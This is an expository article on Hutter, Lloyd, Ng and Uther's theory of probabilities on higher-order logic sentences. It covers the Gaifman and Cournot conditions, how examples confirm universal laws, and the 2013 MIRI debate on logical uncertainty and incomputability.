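# Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther on probabilities for sentences of higher-order logic

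## The question, and what it means to give a sentence a probability

Probability theory usually assigns numbers to events, such as a coin landing heads. Logic studies sentences, which are true or false, and what follows from them. A line of research that began with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in the middle of the twentieth century combines the two by assigning probabilities to sentences, so that each probability measures how strongly someone believes the sentence. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) state the main question of this approach: given a set of sentences, each with some probability of being true, what probability should other sentences have? For example, suppose someone is certain that the first hundred ravens were black, and fairly sure that a bird in the distance is a raven. How strongly should that person believe that the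 bird is black, or that all ravens are?

The four authors are Marcus Hutter and John Lloyd of the Australian National University, Kee Siong Ng of the same university and the software company EMC Greenplum, and William Uther of National ICT Australia and the University of New South Wales. They presented the work at Progic 2011, a workshop in New York on combining probability and logic, and posted the full paper in September 2012. The peer-reviewed version, Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues' *Probabilities on sentences in an expressive logic* (2013), appeared in the *Journal of Applied Logic* that December. Its abstract lists six things that a good assignment of probabilities should do:

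1. agree with the probabilities already given;
2. allow inference that stays consistent;
3. turn into ordinary deduction when the probabilities are 0 and 1;
4. allow Bayesian induction, in which evidence changes degrees of belief by the rules of probability;
5. learn in the limit, as evidence accumulates without end;
6. let examples confirm a universal hypothesis, a sentence of the form "for all x, x has property F".

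Earlier systems had the most trouble with the sixth wish. *Unifying probability and logic for learning*, a shorter workshop paper by the same four authors, says that the inability to confirm universal hypotheses "has plagued most if not all systems so far". Induction, learning and confirmation all depend on the prior, the probability assignment held before any evidence is considered. The other wishes depend mainly on what counts as a probability on sentences, which depends on the logic.

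### The logic

Hutter and his co-authors use a form of higher-order logic based on Alonzo Church's 1940 simple theory of types. Every expression has a type. There is a type of truth values (true and false) and a type of individuals, which might be ravens or numbers. There is also a type α → β for any two types α and β, whose members are functions that take something of type α and return something of type β. A property is a function from individuals to truth values. For example, "black" takes a raven and returns true if the raven is black.

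Constants name particular objects and functions, and variables range over the members of a type. A closed term, such as 0 or 3+5, is an expression without free variables that names an object or function. A sentence is a formula with no free variables, so it makes a definite claim.

The logic is "higher-order" because functions can take other functions as arguments. When the authors formalise the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show contestant looks for a prize behind one of three doors, they introduce a function *unique* that takes a property of doors and returns true when exactly one door has it. They can then use *unique* to say that exactly one door hides the prize, exactly one is the player's choice and exactly one is the host's. Quantifiers are also defined using functions. "For all x, F(x)" abbreviates an equation stating that F is the same function as the one that returns true for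 every argument.

In first-order logic, the more familiar system, variables range only over individuals. This affects how it handles mathematical induction, the principle that any property that holds of 0, and that passes from each number to the next, holds of every number. Higher-order logic can state this principle in a single sentence by quantifying over functions, which represent properties, whereas first-order arithmetic needs an infinite list of axioms, one for each formula. Hutter and colleagues prefer higher-order logic largely because it can state such principles directly, and they describe it as the formalisation of everyday informal mathematics.

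Higher-order logic also suits the project of Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther because a probability density is a function, so a higher-order theory can contain statements about probabilities, such as "this coin lands heads with probability 1/2". Lloyd, Ng and Uther had already worked on reasoning with probabilities inside sentences. The new paper assigns probabilities to the sentences themselves, as degrees of belief, with the aim of combining the two. A reasoner could then believe to degree 0.9 that the coin's chance of heads is 1/2.

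Whether a sentence is true depends on the interpretation, which is a possible world for the language, with domains of objects and functions and a meaning for every constant. A model of a sentence is an interpretation in which the sentence is true, and a valid sentence is true in all interpretations. Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther follow Leon Henkin, who in 1950 relaxed the notion of an interpretation so that the domain for α → β need not contain every function from α to β. It can contain only some of them, as long as every expression of the language still refers to something.

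This relaxation allowed Henkin to prove that every valid sentence has a proof from the axioms. It also gives compactness, the property the paper relies on most, which means that if every finite subset of a set of sentences has a model, then the whole set has a model. This holds because a contradiction can be derived from any set that has no model. The derivation is finite, so it uses only finitely many of the sentences, and those sentences have no model either.

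Compactness allows unintended interpretations of arithmetic. Add to the axioms of arithmetic a new constant c and the sentences "c is not 0", "c is not 1", "c is not 2" and so on. Any finite number of these sentences can be true together, because c can name some larger number. By compactness they can all be true together, so there is an interpretation in which c names a "number" outside the series 0, 1, 2, …. If Henkin had required domains to contain every function, the induction axiom would have excluded such interpretations, and compactness would have failed. Hutter and colleagues remark that most of their development would work in any logic that has compactness, so the advantage of higher-order logic is mostly that it is more convenient for expressing things.

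### From sentences to possible worlds

A probability on sentences, in the paper's definition, is a function μ that gives each sentence a non-negative number and meets two conditions:

- If φ is valid, then μ(φ) = 1.
- If φ and ψ exclude each other, meaning that no interpretation makes both true, then μ(φ or ψ) = μ(φ) + μ(ψ).

The number μ(φ) is the degree of belief that φ is true. Since "φ or not φ" is valid, μ(φ) and μ(not φ) add up to 1. If φ implies ψ, then φ and "not ψ" exclude each other, so μ(φ) + μ(not ψ) is at most 1, and therefore μ(φ) is at most μ(ψ). Someone with coherent beliefs cannot be more confident of a sentence than of something it implies. Logically equivalent sentences imply each other, so they must have the same probability.

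Evidence enters through conditional probability. If μ(ψ) is above zero, the probability of φ given ψ is

μ(φ | ψ) = μ(φ and ψ) / μ(ψ).

Suppose someone gives probability 0.3 to "all ravens are black" and 0.8 to "raven 1 is black". The first sentence implies the second, so their conjunction is equivalent to the first. After seeing that raven 1 is black, this person should therefore give "all ravens are black" probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The conditional values again form a probability on sentences, so the person can update them in the same way after seeing the next raven.

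Standard mathematical probabilities, unlike these, are assigned to sets of outcomes and must be countably additive, meaning that they add up over infinite sequences of disjoint sets. But the two notions match. Given any probability over sets of interpretations, we can define μ(φ) as the probability of the set of models of φ, and both conditions hold. Conversely, given μ, we can assign the value μ(φ) to the set of models of φ. This assignment adds up over finitely many disjoint sets, and the question is whether it also does so over infinitely many.

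Suppose that each of the sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … is implied by the next, and that no interpretation makes them all true. By compactness, some φₙ already has no model, so the probabilities reach 0 after finitely many steps. This is enough for countable additivity. Carathéodory's extension theorem then extends the assignment in exactly one way to all the sets needed for probability theory, provided the language has only countably many constants. A degree of belief in a sentence is therefore the total probability of the interpretations, or possible worlds, in which it is true.

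### When given beliefs fit together

Nobody starts with a number for every sentence. The practical case is a finite list φ₁, …, φₙ with a number for each, and the question is whether any probability on all sentences agrees with the list. Hutter and colleagues answer it by splitting the possibilities into the 2ⁿ combinations in which each listed sentence is either true or false. The list extends to all sentences exactly when one can give each combination a weight such that

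- no weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1;
- for each φᵢ, the combinations in which φᵢ is true have weights that add up to its given probability;
- every combination without a model has weight 0.

The table shows the four weights with probability 0.7 for "all ravens are black" and 0.5 for "raven 1 is black", and then with the two probabilities swapped.

| Combination | Weight with 0.7 for the law, 0.5 for raven 1 | Weight with 0.5 for the law, 0.7 for raven 1 |
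|---|---|---|
| All ravens black, raven 1 black | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| All ravens black, raven 1 not black (impossible) | 0 | 0 |
| Not all ravens black, raven 1 black | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Not all ravens black, raven 1 not black | 0.5 | 0.3 |

No probability on sentences agrees with the original numbers, because they make the general law more probable than an instance it implies, which would require one weight to be negative. With the numbers exchanged, an extension exists. To build one, Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther take a probability ξ that is above zero for every sentence that has a model, and use it to divide up the weight within each combination. They then get the probability of a new sentence φ by multiplying each possible combination's weight by ξ(φ | combination) and adding the results.

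Usually there are many extensions. With the weights in the last column, the probability of "raven 2 is black" can be anything from 0.5 to 1. It must be at least 0.5 because the general law implies it, and it can be as high as 1 because some other raven could be the exception. So the given beliefs are rarely enough to answer the paper's opening question. Hutter et al. therefore choose the extension closest to a prior by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If all the given sentences are certain, this amounts to conditioning the prior on them.

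The test is also hard to apply, because the number of combinations doubles with every sentence added and no algorithm can decide in general whether a combination has a model. A simpler check is enough if, for any two sentences on the list, either they exclude each other or one implies the other. Contradictions must get probability 0, and if several mutually exclusive sentences all imply another sentence, their probabilities must add up to no more than that sentence's probability. The two must be equal if that sentence implies that at least one of them is true.

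### The debt to Gaifman and Snir

Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther acknowledge that much of this was already known for first-order logic. Carnap set up the first programme of this kind, but his language had names, finitely many one-place predicates and no quantifiers, so it could not express the statement that all ravens are black. Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, covered full first-order languages and arbitrary probabilities. Haim Gaifman had worked on the foundations of probability as Carnap's research assistant, according to Columbia University's page *Haim Gaifman*. A condition that ties the probability of a general statement to the probabilities of its instances is named after him.

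Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, then developed the theory at length for the language of arithmetic with some "empirical" predicates added, so that P(13) might mean that the thirteenth toss of a coin lands heads. Their possible worlds all have the same natural numbers, addition and multiplication, and differ only in the empirical facts. Gaifman and Snir treat a probability as an initial point of view that evidence then changes. They call it dogmatic to the extent that it gives 0 to consistent sentences, because no evidence can raise a probability of 0.

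Hutter and colleagues extend this programme, including its preference for undogmatic priors, from first-order arithmetic to arbitrary theories in higher-order logic. Once the numbers are no longer fixed in advance, an interpretation may contain objects that no closed term names, so they have to restate Gaifman's condition to allow for such interpretations. They also add the results on extending partial beliefs and the use of relative entropy. They acknowledge that some of the other results carry over easily from the first-order case, and they present their paper partly as a survey, with proofs, of ideas in Gaifman and Snir's long and technical article that they thought deserved more readers.

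### Certainty about every theorem

Every valid sentence has probability 1, however long its shortest proof. A sentence is never less probable than one that implies it, so if the axioms of arithmetic have probability 1, so does each of their theorems. The framework therefore reduces to deduction when the probabilities are 0 and 1, which is the third wish on the list. Anyone whose beliefs fit the definition is also logically omniscient, meaning that they are at once certain of everything that follows from what they are certain of.

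No human reasoner is like that. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. Nobody can compute it in a reasonable time, and most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. Yet the axioms of arithmetic determine the digit, so a coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms has to give one digit probability 1 and the other nine probability 0. Similarly, someone who has not tried dividing a large number N could reasonably give it a probability of about 1/ln N of being prime, or roughly 1 in 230 for a hundred-digit number, but the coherent reasoner has to give 0 or 1.

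Raven 1 is black in some interpretations and white in others, and only observation can settle which colour it actually is. This is uncertainty about the world, which conditional probability is designed to handle. Uncertainty about a digit of π, by contrast, is logical uncertainty. The digit is the same in every interpretation that satisfies the axioms, but the reasoner lacks the time to calculate it. Yuan points out that conditioning cannot represent the progress made by calculating, because a newly proved theorem already had probability 1.

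The omniscience is stronger in Gaifman and Snir's framework. Their worlds all share the same numbers, so every true sentence of arithmetic gets probability 1, even if it can't be proved from a given set of axioms. Gaifman later considered reasoners with limited means in *Reasoning with limited resources and assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements* (2004). Hutter and colleagues work with the ideal case and leave open how a reasoner with finite computing power might approximate it.

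## How examples can confirm a general law

Suppose someone who knows nothing about ravens treats the colour of each one as the toss of a fair coin, so that each is black with probability 1/2 whatever the colours of the others. This prior, which Hutter and colleagues discuss under the heading "naive black ravens", makes learning impossible. The probability that the first n ravens are all black is (1/2)ⁿ, so after seeing n black ravens, the person gives the next one a probability of (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹/(1/2)ⁿ = 1/2 of being black, the same as before seeing any.

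The general law "All ravens are black" implies that the next m ravens are black, so its probability is at most (1/2)ᵐ for every m. The law therefore has probability 0, both at the start and after any number of black ravens, which means the person is always certain that a non-black raven exists.

A less naive prior lets us predict the next raven's color but still can't confirm that all ravens are black. Suppose the share of black ravens is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n black ravens, the next one is black with probability (n+1)/(n+2), which approaches 1 as n grows. But the law is true only if the share is exactly 1, and this prior gives every exact value probability 0, which no evidence can raise. Hutter had already made this criticism in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007).

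An old remedy is to give the law some probability from the start. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) discusses how the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch, the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane did this by giving positive probability to particular values of the share, such as 1. It also notes that if "share" means the long-run frequency, a share of 1 still allows exceptions, because a few white ravens among infinitely many black ones don't change the frequency. Giving the probability directly to the sentence "for all x, x is black" avoids this ambiguity. Hutter et al. conclude that a prior has to take quantified sentences into account from the beginning, even if its user only wants to predict whether the next raven is black.

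### Exceptions without a name

A positive prior is not enough, though. Observations concern particular ravens, which the language refers to by closed terms, while the law covers everything in the domain. Suppose the ravens are numbered. As the previous section explained, some interpretations contain extra "numbers" outside the series 0, 1, 2, …. In one of these, every raven with an ordinary number might be black while a raven with an extra number is white, so the law would be false even though every instance that anyone could check is true.

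Hutter and colleagues distinguish such cases by defining a separating interpretation. An interpretation is separating if, whenever two closed terms r and s name different functions, there is a closed term t such that r(t) and s(t) differ. Let r be the property F and let s be the property that is true of everything. If F is not true of everything, r and s are different functions, so some named object must lack F. Every false universal hypothesis therefore has a named counterexample in a separating interpretation. Unnamed objects may exist, but any property expressible in the language that is true of one of them is also true of some named object.

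The Gaifman condition is the corresponding requirement on probabilities. Let t₁, t₂, t₃, … be a list of all closed terms of the right type. A probability μ is Gaifman if, for every property F that the language can express,

μ(for all x, F(x)) = limit, as n grows, of μ(F(t₁) and F(t₂) and … and F(tₙ)).

The list needs only one term from each group of provably equal terms. For the natural numbers, 0, 1, 2, … is enough, and the list can omit terms such as 3+5.

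The law implies each of the conjunctions, so the left side is never larger than the right. The difference between them is the total probability of the interpretations in which F has an exception but no named exception. The Gaifman condition requires this difference to be zero for every F. A language with countably many constants has only countably many such differences, so their sum is also zero. A probability is therefore Gaifman exactly when it gives all its weight to separating interpretations.

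Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, trace the name "Gaifman's condition" to a 1966 paper by Dana Scott and Peter Krauss. They also prove that the condition holds automatically if every object in every possible world has a name, as in the framework of Gaifman and Snir. "All swans are white" then amounts to "swan 1 is white, swan 2 is white, and so on". Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther also allow worlds with unnamed objects, so the condition is a real restriction in their framework.

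### How open-minded a prior can be

The other requirement keeps the prior from ruling things out too early. Antoine Augustin Cournot, a nineteenth-century French mathematician, held that an event of probability zero, singled out in advance, will not happen. Hutter and colleagues turn this around, so that whatever is possible must have a probability above zero. They state the requirement in two strengths:

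- A probability is Cournot if every sentence with a separating model has a probability above zero.
- It is strongly Cournot if every sentence with any model at all has a probability above zero.

The strong version looks like the natural one for an open-minded reasoner, but it can conflict with the Gaifman condition. Take a language whose only constants are a, which names an individual, and p, which stands for a property. Consider the sentence "a has p, yet something lacks p". It has a model, for example one with two objects, of which only a has p. But "everything has p" has just one instance to check, "a has p", so a Gaifman probability must give these two sentences the same value. Hence

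μ(a has p, yet something lacks p) = μ(a has p) − μ(everything has p) = 0.

A strongly Cournot probability must give the same sentence a value above zero, so no probability on this language can be both Gaifman and strongly Cournot. Hutter and colleagues keep the Gaifman condition and require only the weaker Cournot condition.

A drawback of Gaifman priors is that they can rule out hypotheses about unnamed objects before any evidence comes in. In the small language above, such a prior assigns probability 1 to a being the only individual, because the only instance of "everything is identical to a" is "a is identical to a".

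How much this matters depends on the language. Mercier and colleagues describe a practical defence that inductive logic only has to help with the individuals we actually come across, and we can number these in sequence even if there are more individuals than anyone could list. This is convincing for ravens that we number as we see them, but less convincing for questions about what exists, such as whether there is a second individual at all.

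Adding names to the language helps to some extent, since Hutter and colleagues show that any sentence with a model also has a separating model once there are enough extra names. If the small language gains a second name b, then "a has p, yet something lacks p" has a separating model in which b lacks p, and a Cournot prior must give the sentence positive probability. But every new name also adds an instance to check before the law is confirmed. The description operator, common in higher-order logic, causes this problem because it forms terms such as "the raven that is not black", which would name a white raven outside the ordinary series. Seeing ravens 0, 1, 2, … would then no longer cover all the instances, and the observations could fail to bring the law's probability to 1 even in the limit. Hutter and colleagues therefore leave the operator out of their logic.

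### When the probability of a law approaches 1

The paper's central theorem on induction shows why these two conditions are the right ones. Hutter and colleagues say that μ can confirm a universal hypothesis if the probability of the hypothesis approaches 1 as more of its named instances turn out to be true. Philosophers often use "confirm" in a weaker sense, to mean only that the evidence raises the probability.

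L stands for "for all x, F(x)" and Eₙ for "F(t₁) and … and F(tₙ)". The first half of the theorem is that μ can confirm L exactly when μ(L) is above zero and μ(Eₙ) approaches μ(L).

The proof is short. Since L implies Eₙ, the definition of conditional probability gives

μ(L | Eₙ) = μ(L) / μ(Eₙ).

If μ(L) = 0, this fraction is 0 whenever it is defined, so examples never raise the probability of L. If μ(L) > 0, then μ(Eₙ) never increases as n grows and never falls below μ(L), so it approaches a limit e ≥ μ(L). The fraction then approaches μ(L)/e, which equals 1 exactly when e = μ(L).

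An example with ravens shows both outcomes. Suppose someone gives probability 0.1 to the law that all ravens are black and 0.9 to the hypothesis that a fair coin decides each raven's color. The probability of n black ravens in a row is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)ⁿ. As n grows, this falls toward 0.1, the probability of the law, so seeing more black ravens raises the law's probability toward 1. Now move half of that 0.1 to a world in which every numbered raven is black but an unnamed raven is not. The probability of n black ravens stays the same, but the law starts at 0.05, so the same observations raise its probability only toward 1/2.

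| Black ravens seen | Law 0.1, coins 0.9 | Law 0.05, unnamed exception 0.05, coins 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.496 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.5 |

When the exception is unnamed, each black raven still raises the probability of the law, but only by eliminating the coins. No observation can distinguish the law from its rival, so their probabilities remain equal however many ravens are observed.

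The second half of the theorem extends this from one law to all of them: μ can confirm every universal hypothesis that has a separating model exactly when μ is both Gaifman and Cournot. That the two conditions are sufficient follows directly from the first half. That they are necessary takes two small tricks:

1. Any sentence ψ is equivalent to the universal hypothesis "for all x, ψ and x = x". If μ can confirm every hypothesis with a separating model, every sentence with a separating model must therefore have a positive probability, so μ is Cournot.
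2. The first half also gives the Gaifman equation for every law with a separating model. If a law L has none, some separating interpretation makes it false, and there a named object t lacks F. Let χ be "t lacks F". The hypothesis "for all x, F(x) or χ" does have a separating model, so the Gaifman equation holds for it. Since χ excludes both L and any conjunction that contains F(t), subtracting μ(χ) from both sides leaves the equation for L.

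The mixture of the law and the coins is not Cournot. For example, it gives probability 0 to "every raven except number 7 is black", and no observations could raise that probability. The theorem requires a prior that covers every such hypothesis at once, so adding positive probability for one rule after another is not enough.

### Building such a prior

Hutter and colleagues prove that one exists for any language with countably many constants. (The language also has to name at least one individual, since otherwise it has no separating interpretations.) The construction is simple to describe:

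1. List all sentences that have a separating model as χ₁, χ₂, χ₃, ….
2. For each χᵢ, pick one separating interpretation Iᵢ in which it is true.
3. Give Iᵢ the mass 1/(i(i+1)), adding the masses together if the same interpretation comes up more than once.
4. Let the probability of a sentence be the total mass of the chosen interpretations in which it is true.

The masses are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. Each equals 1/i − 1/(i+1), so all terms after the initial 1 cancel and the sum is 1. The resulting probability is Cournot because each χᵢ is true in Iᵢ and so has probability at least 1/(i(i+1)). It is Gaifman because only separating interpretations have any mass.

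Each chosen world in which not all ravens are black contains a named exception, say raven 500. If the first 500 ravens turn out to be black, that world's probability falls to zero and the probabilities of the remaining worlds rise proportionally. As long as the ravens keep being black, every world that violates the law is eventually ruled out, while those that satisfy it remain. The construction does not provide a way to calculate these probabilities, because no algorithm can determine in general which sentences have a separating model.

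Picking a single world for each sentence is only one option. Hutter et al. prove that a probability is Cournot exactly when it is a weighted average of probabilities μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, …, where all the weights are positive and each μᵢ gives χᵢ probability 1. The average is also Gaifman exactly when we can choose every μᵢ to be Gaifman. So we can look for one probability per hypothesis and mix them, instead of looking for a single prior that works for infinitely many hypotheses at once.

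They also describe probabilities with a tree, which extends the weighted combinations of the previous section to a list of all sentences. Each branch splits at level n according to whether the nth sentence is true or false, and its weight divides between the two continuations. Every probability on sentences corresponds to such a tree, and the probability is Cournot exactly when every branch with a separating model has positive weight.

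For Gaifman probabilities the authors found only a sufficient condition. The condition is roughly that whenever a branch includes "something lacks F", all its weight goes to a continuation in which one particular named object lacks F. A single tree of this kind gives probability 0 to that object having F while another lacks it, so it is not Cournot, although a suitable mixture of such trees is. In 2012 they called a complete description of Gaifman probabilities in terms of trees "a major open problem".

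### Fitting the prior to given beliefs

A prior ξ of this kind does not yet contain anyone's actual opinions. Once someone has fixed coherent probabilities for a few sentences, Hutter and colleagues choose the extension with the smallest relative entropy to ξ. For a finite set of combinations c of true and false sentences, the relative entropy of μ to ξ is

the sum over all c of μ(c) × log(μ(c)/ξ(c)),

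and for the whole language it is the limit of these sums as more sentences come in. It is 0 if μ and ξ are equal, and otherwise positive.

The solution multiplies ξ by a constant factor within each combination of truth values for the given sentences. This factor is the product of the numbers e^λⱼ for the given sentences φⱼ that are true in the combination (or 1 if none are), divided by a constant that makes the total probability 1. The numbers λⱼ are those that give the sentences φⱼ their required probabilities.

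For example, suppose the prior gives probability 0.2 to the law that all ravens are black and 0.6 to "raven 1 is black". Someone then sees raven 1 from a distance and raises the probability that it is black to 0.9.

| Combination | Prior | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ravens black | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Raven 1 black, but not all ravens | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Raven 1 not black | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

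Here e^λ is 6 and the constant is 4, so the factors are 6/4 and 1/4, and the law's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Leaving it at 0.2 and putting the whole increase on "raven 1 black, but not all ravens" would also agree with the new value of 0.9, but the relative entropy to the prior would be about 0.253, compared with 0.226 for the solution in the table. This alternative would also change the odds between the law and its rival from 1:2 to 2:7, although observing raven 1 gave no reason to favour either.

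If ξ is Gaifman, the fitted probability is too, and it gives a positive value to every sentence that has a positive value under ξ, unless the given beliefs rule it out. The fitted probability need not be Cournot. For example, someone who is certain that raven 1 is black should give probability 0 to "raven 1 is white", even though that sentence has a separating model.

### How long confirmation can take

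These results guarantee only what happens in the limit. Hutter and colleagues acknowledge the objection that real experience is always finite, so only results about finite evidence matter in practice. They answer that results about the limit are usually easier to get first and can then be improved. They call their priors good "at least asymptotically". Mercier and colleagues, discussing probabilities that an algorithm can reach only in the limit, point out that sensible scientists rely on results about the limit only when the rate of convergence is reasonable. By that standard, the confirmation theorem is incomplete because it gives no rate.

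The law's starting probability can be tiny. If the law is the thousandth sentence on the list, the construction above guarantees it a probability of only 1/(1000 × 1001), or about one in a million. Suppose it starts there, and the rest of the probability goes to the hypothesis that each raven's colour is settled by a separate fair coin flip. The law would then have a probability of about 0.001 after 10 black ravens, 0.51 after 20 and 0.999 after 30.

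The law's probability rises quickly against fair coins because each black raven halves their weight. Suppose instead that the law has prior probability 0.1 and the other 0.9 goes to a prior on which every share of black ravens is equally likely. The law's probability after n black ravens is then (n+1)/(n+10). After 10 ravens this is 0.55, compared with 0.99 against fair coins. Reaching 0.99 takes about 900 ravens.

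Confirming a general law can take arbitrarily many examples, even when the prior is both Gaifman and Cournot. For example, such a prior can give probability 0.999 to a separating interpretation in which the first million ravens are black and the next one is white, and distribute the remaining 0.001 by the construction above. After a million black ravens in a row, the probability that all ravens are black is still no more than about 0.001.

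## What the prior says about arithmetic, and the 2013 dispute at MIRI

Confirmation can be slow, and nobody can calculate the prior, because no algorithm can recognise every sentence that has a separating model. Hutter and colleagues sketch an agent that records what it sees each second and works out how strongly to believe that all ravens are black. They call this agent "fictitious" because many of its operations are incomputable, and they say that how to approximate those operations is "an open problem".

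Hutter and his colleagues explain how much work would remain if someone had a method for recognising separating models, even an incomplete one. The ith hypothesis on the list has weight 1/(i(i+1)), so all the hypotheses after the mth have a total weight of 1/(m+1). The first hundred hypotheses would therefore be enough to find a probability to within 0.01, each with a tree of true and false sentences that reaches down to the sentence in question. Answering a new question or getting more precision would mean extending these trees rather than rebuilding them, because rebuilding could lead to different choices each time, and the probabilities might then converge to the wrong values.

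The shorter workshop paper by Hutter and colleagues restates that suitable priors exist. *Unifying Logic and Probability for Learning* (2015), a blog post by one of them, asks everyone who designs a probabilistic logic to explain how that logic approximates Gaifman's theory, but offers no approximation of its own.

### Numbers that only a description can name

The prior's implications for arithmetic depend on which numbers have names in the language. Hutter and colleagues give an example in which the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, … exist alongside a second series …, c−1, c, c+1, … that is endless in both directions. A property B holds of everything except c. If the language has only 0 and "the successor of", its closed terms name only ordinary numbers, so c has no name. The interpretation is therefore not separating, and a Gaifman prior gives it no weight.

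Adding the description operator, which Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther leave out of their logic, would change this. "The x that lacks B" would name c, "the successor of the x that lacks B" would name c+1, and "the x whose successor lacks B" would name c−1. Every member of the second series could be named this way, so the Gaifman condition would no longer exclude the interpretation, and the exception could block confirmation, as the white raven did in the previous section.

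Hutter and colleagues know of no extra axioms that would prevent this. Leaving the operator out loses little, because a longer sentence can express the same thing. Instead of "the x with B is even", one can write "exactly one thing has B, and it is even", with a convention for cases where nothing has B or more than one thing does.

### Demski's argument

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had a different reason to study probabilities on sentences. It wanted a mathematical theory of reliable AI systems. Such a system has to reason about programs, including ones it might write itself, whose code it can read but whose output it has no time to compute, so it faces logical uncertainty. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn, 2013), a note from a MIRI workshop, describes this uncertainty in a mathematician with a finite memory,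 who keeps only some sentences in mind and may be unsure of any statement whose proof requires a sentence not among them.

Participants at an earlier workshop, in July 2013, discussed something close to the Gaifman condition and decided it was probably a bad idea. Abram Demski of the University of Southern California explained why in a mailing-list exchange with Hutter that month.

The argument starts from facts that a computation can check, such as 2+3=5. Peano's axioms imply all of these facts, so we can condition the prior on the axioms. In higher-order logic, the axioms can be written as one sentence that has a separating model. A Cournot prior assigns this sentence a positive probability, so the conditional probabilities are defined. Let R be any relation between numbers that a computation can check.

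1. **One quantifier.** If "there is an x such that R(x)" is true, then R(n) is true for some number n. R(n) has probability 1, and so does the sentence it implies. If "for all x, R(x)" is true, then R(0), R(1), R(2), … all have probability 1, and so does every finite conjunction of them. By the Gaifman condition, the probability of the general sentence is the limit of these, which is 1.
2. **Two quantifiers.** If "for all x there is a y such that R(x,y)" is true, then each instance "there is a y such that R(n,y)" is a true sentence with one quantifier. Each instance has probability 1 by step 1, and the Gaifman condition again gives the general sentence probability 1. If "there is an x such that for all y, R(x,y)" is true, one of its instances has probability 1 and implies it.
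3. **More quantifiers.** The same reasoning works for three quantifiers, then four, and so on. Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one with finitely many quantifiers in front of a checkable part, so every true one has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0.

Logicians call sentences of the form "for all x, R(x)" Π1 and those of the form "for all x there is a y such that R(x,y)" Π2. "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" is Π1. "There are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2" is Π2, because it means that for every x there is such a pair above x. A Gaifman prior that assigns probability 1 to Peano's axioms also assigns each of these sentences probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, whether or not anyone has proved or disproved it.

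This also applies to Kurt Gödel's sentence, a true Π1 sentence that the axioms cannot prove. It is false in some interpretations of the axioms, but only because of exceptions outside the ordinary numbers, and a Gaifman prior gives zero probability to exceptions without names. Mercier and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for first-order arithmetic: a Gaifman probability that is certain of Peano's axioms must give probability 1 to every sentence true of the ordinary numbers and 0 to every false one.

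The argument assumes that every closed term for a number names an ordinary number. In step 1, the truth of "for all x, R(x)" guarantees only R(0), R(1), R(2) and so on, whereas the Gaifman condition covers every closed term. With a description operator, "the smallest x that lacks R" could name an exception that is not an ordinary number, and a Gaifman prior could then give Gödel's sentence a probability below 1. Omitting the operator therefore lets observations confirm laws about numbers, but also forces the prior to give every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1.

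### Why no algorithm can approximate this

A probability is computably approximable if an algorithm can take any sentence and output an endless sequence of values that converges to the sentence's probability. Suppose a Gaifman prior conditioned on Peano's axioms were computably approximable. A sentence of arithmetic would then be true exactly when, from some point on, all its values are above 1/2. Arithmetic can express this condition, so some formula of arithmetic would hold of exactly the code numbers of true sentences.

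The logician Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula exists. If one did, we could construct a sentence that is true exactly when the formula does not hold of the sentence's own code number. That sentence would be true exactly when it is not true.

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks sets of numbers by how many alternating quantifiers a formula needs to define them. The sets that an algorithm can decide are at the bottom. The sets that an algorithm can decide in the limit, changing its answer at most finitely often before settling on the right one, are a little higher. Tarski's theorem implies that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of true sentences of arithmetic, so this set is not at any level. A prior that determines this set is therefore outside the hierarchy too, and no algorithm can compute it, even in the limit.

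The Gaifman condition causes this. Mercier and colleagues show that, without it, some coherent probabilities that give Peano's axioms probability 1 can be computably approximated. Their method goes through all sentences in order and accepts each one unless the sentences accepted so far refute it. This gives every sentence probability 0 or 1, so they mix several such assignments, each starting from different empirical facts, to get a probability that evidence can change.

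No algorithm can calculate even these probabilities to within 1/4. If one could, its outputs would be at least 3/4 for every provable sentence and at most 1/4 for every refutable one, and logicians have long known that no algorithm can separate the two groups.

### Hutter's two replies

Hutter agreed that the prior gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1 once it is conditioned on Peano's axioms, but he did not consider this a fault, because the prior is meant to model induction and uncertainty about unprovable truths is a different subject. In his view, someone who doubts that 1+1=2 should treat the axioms as universal hypotheses and individual results as data. Each checked case of "x+0=x", for example, supports the general law, whose probability approaches 1 as it did in the raven example.

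This reply clarifies what the prior is for, but it doesn't help the kind of reasoner MIRI had in mind. Someone who already accepts the axioms and wonders about a distant digit of π doesn't need evidence that the axioms are true. They need to work out what the axioms imply, and a coherent prior doesn't allow uncertainty about that.

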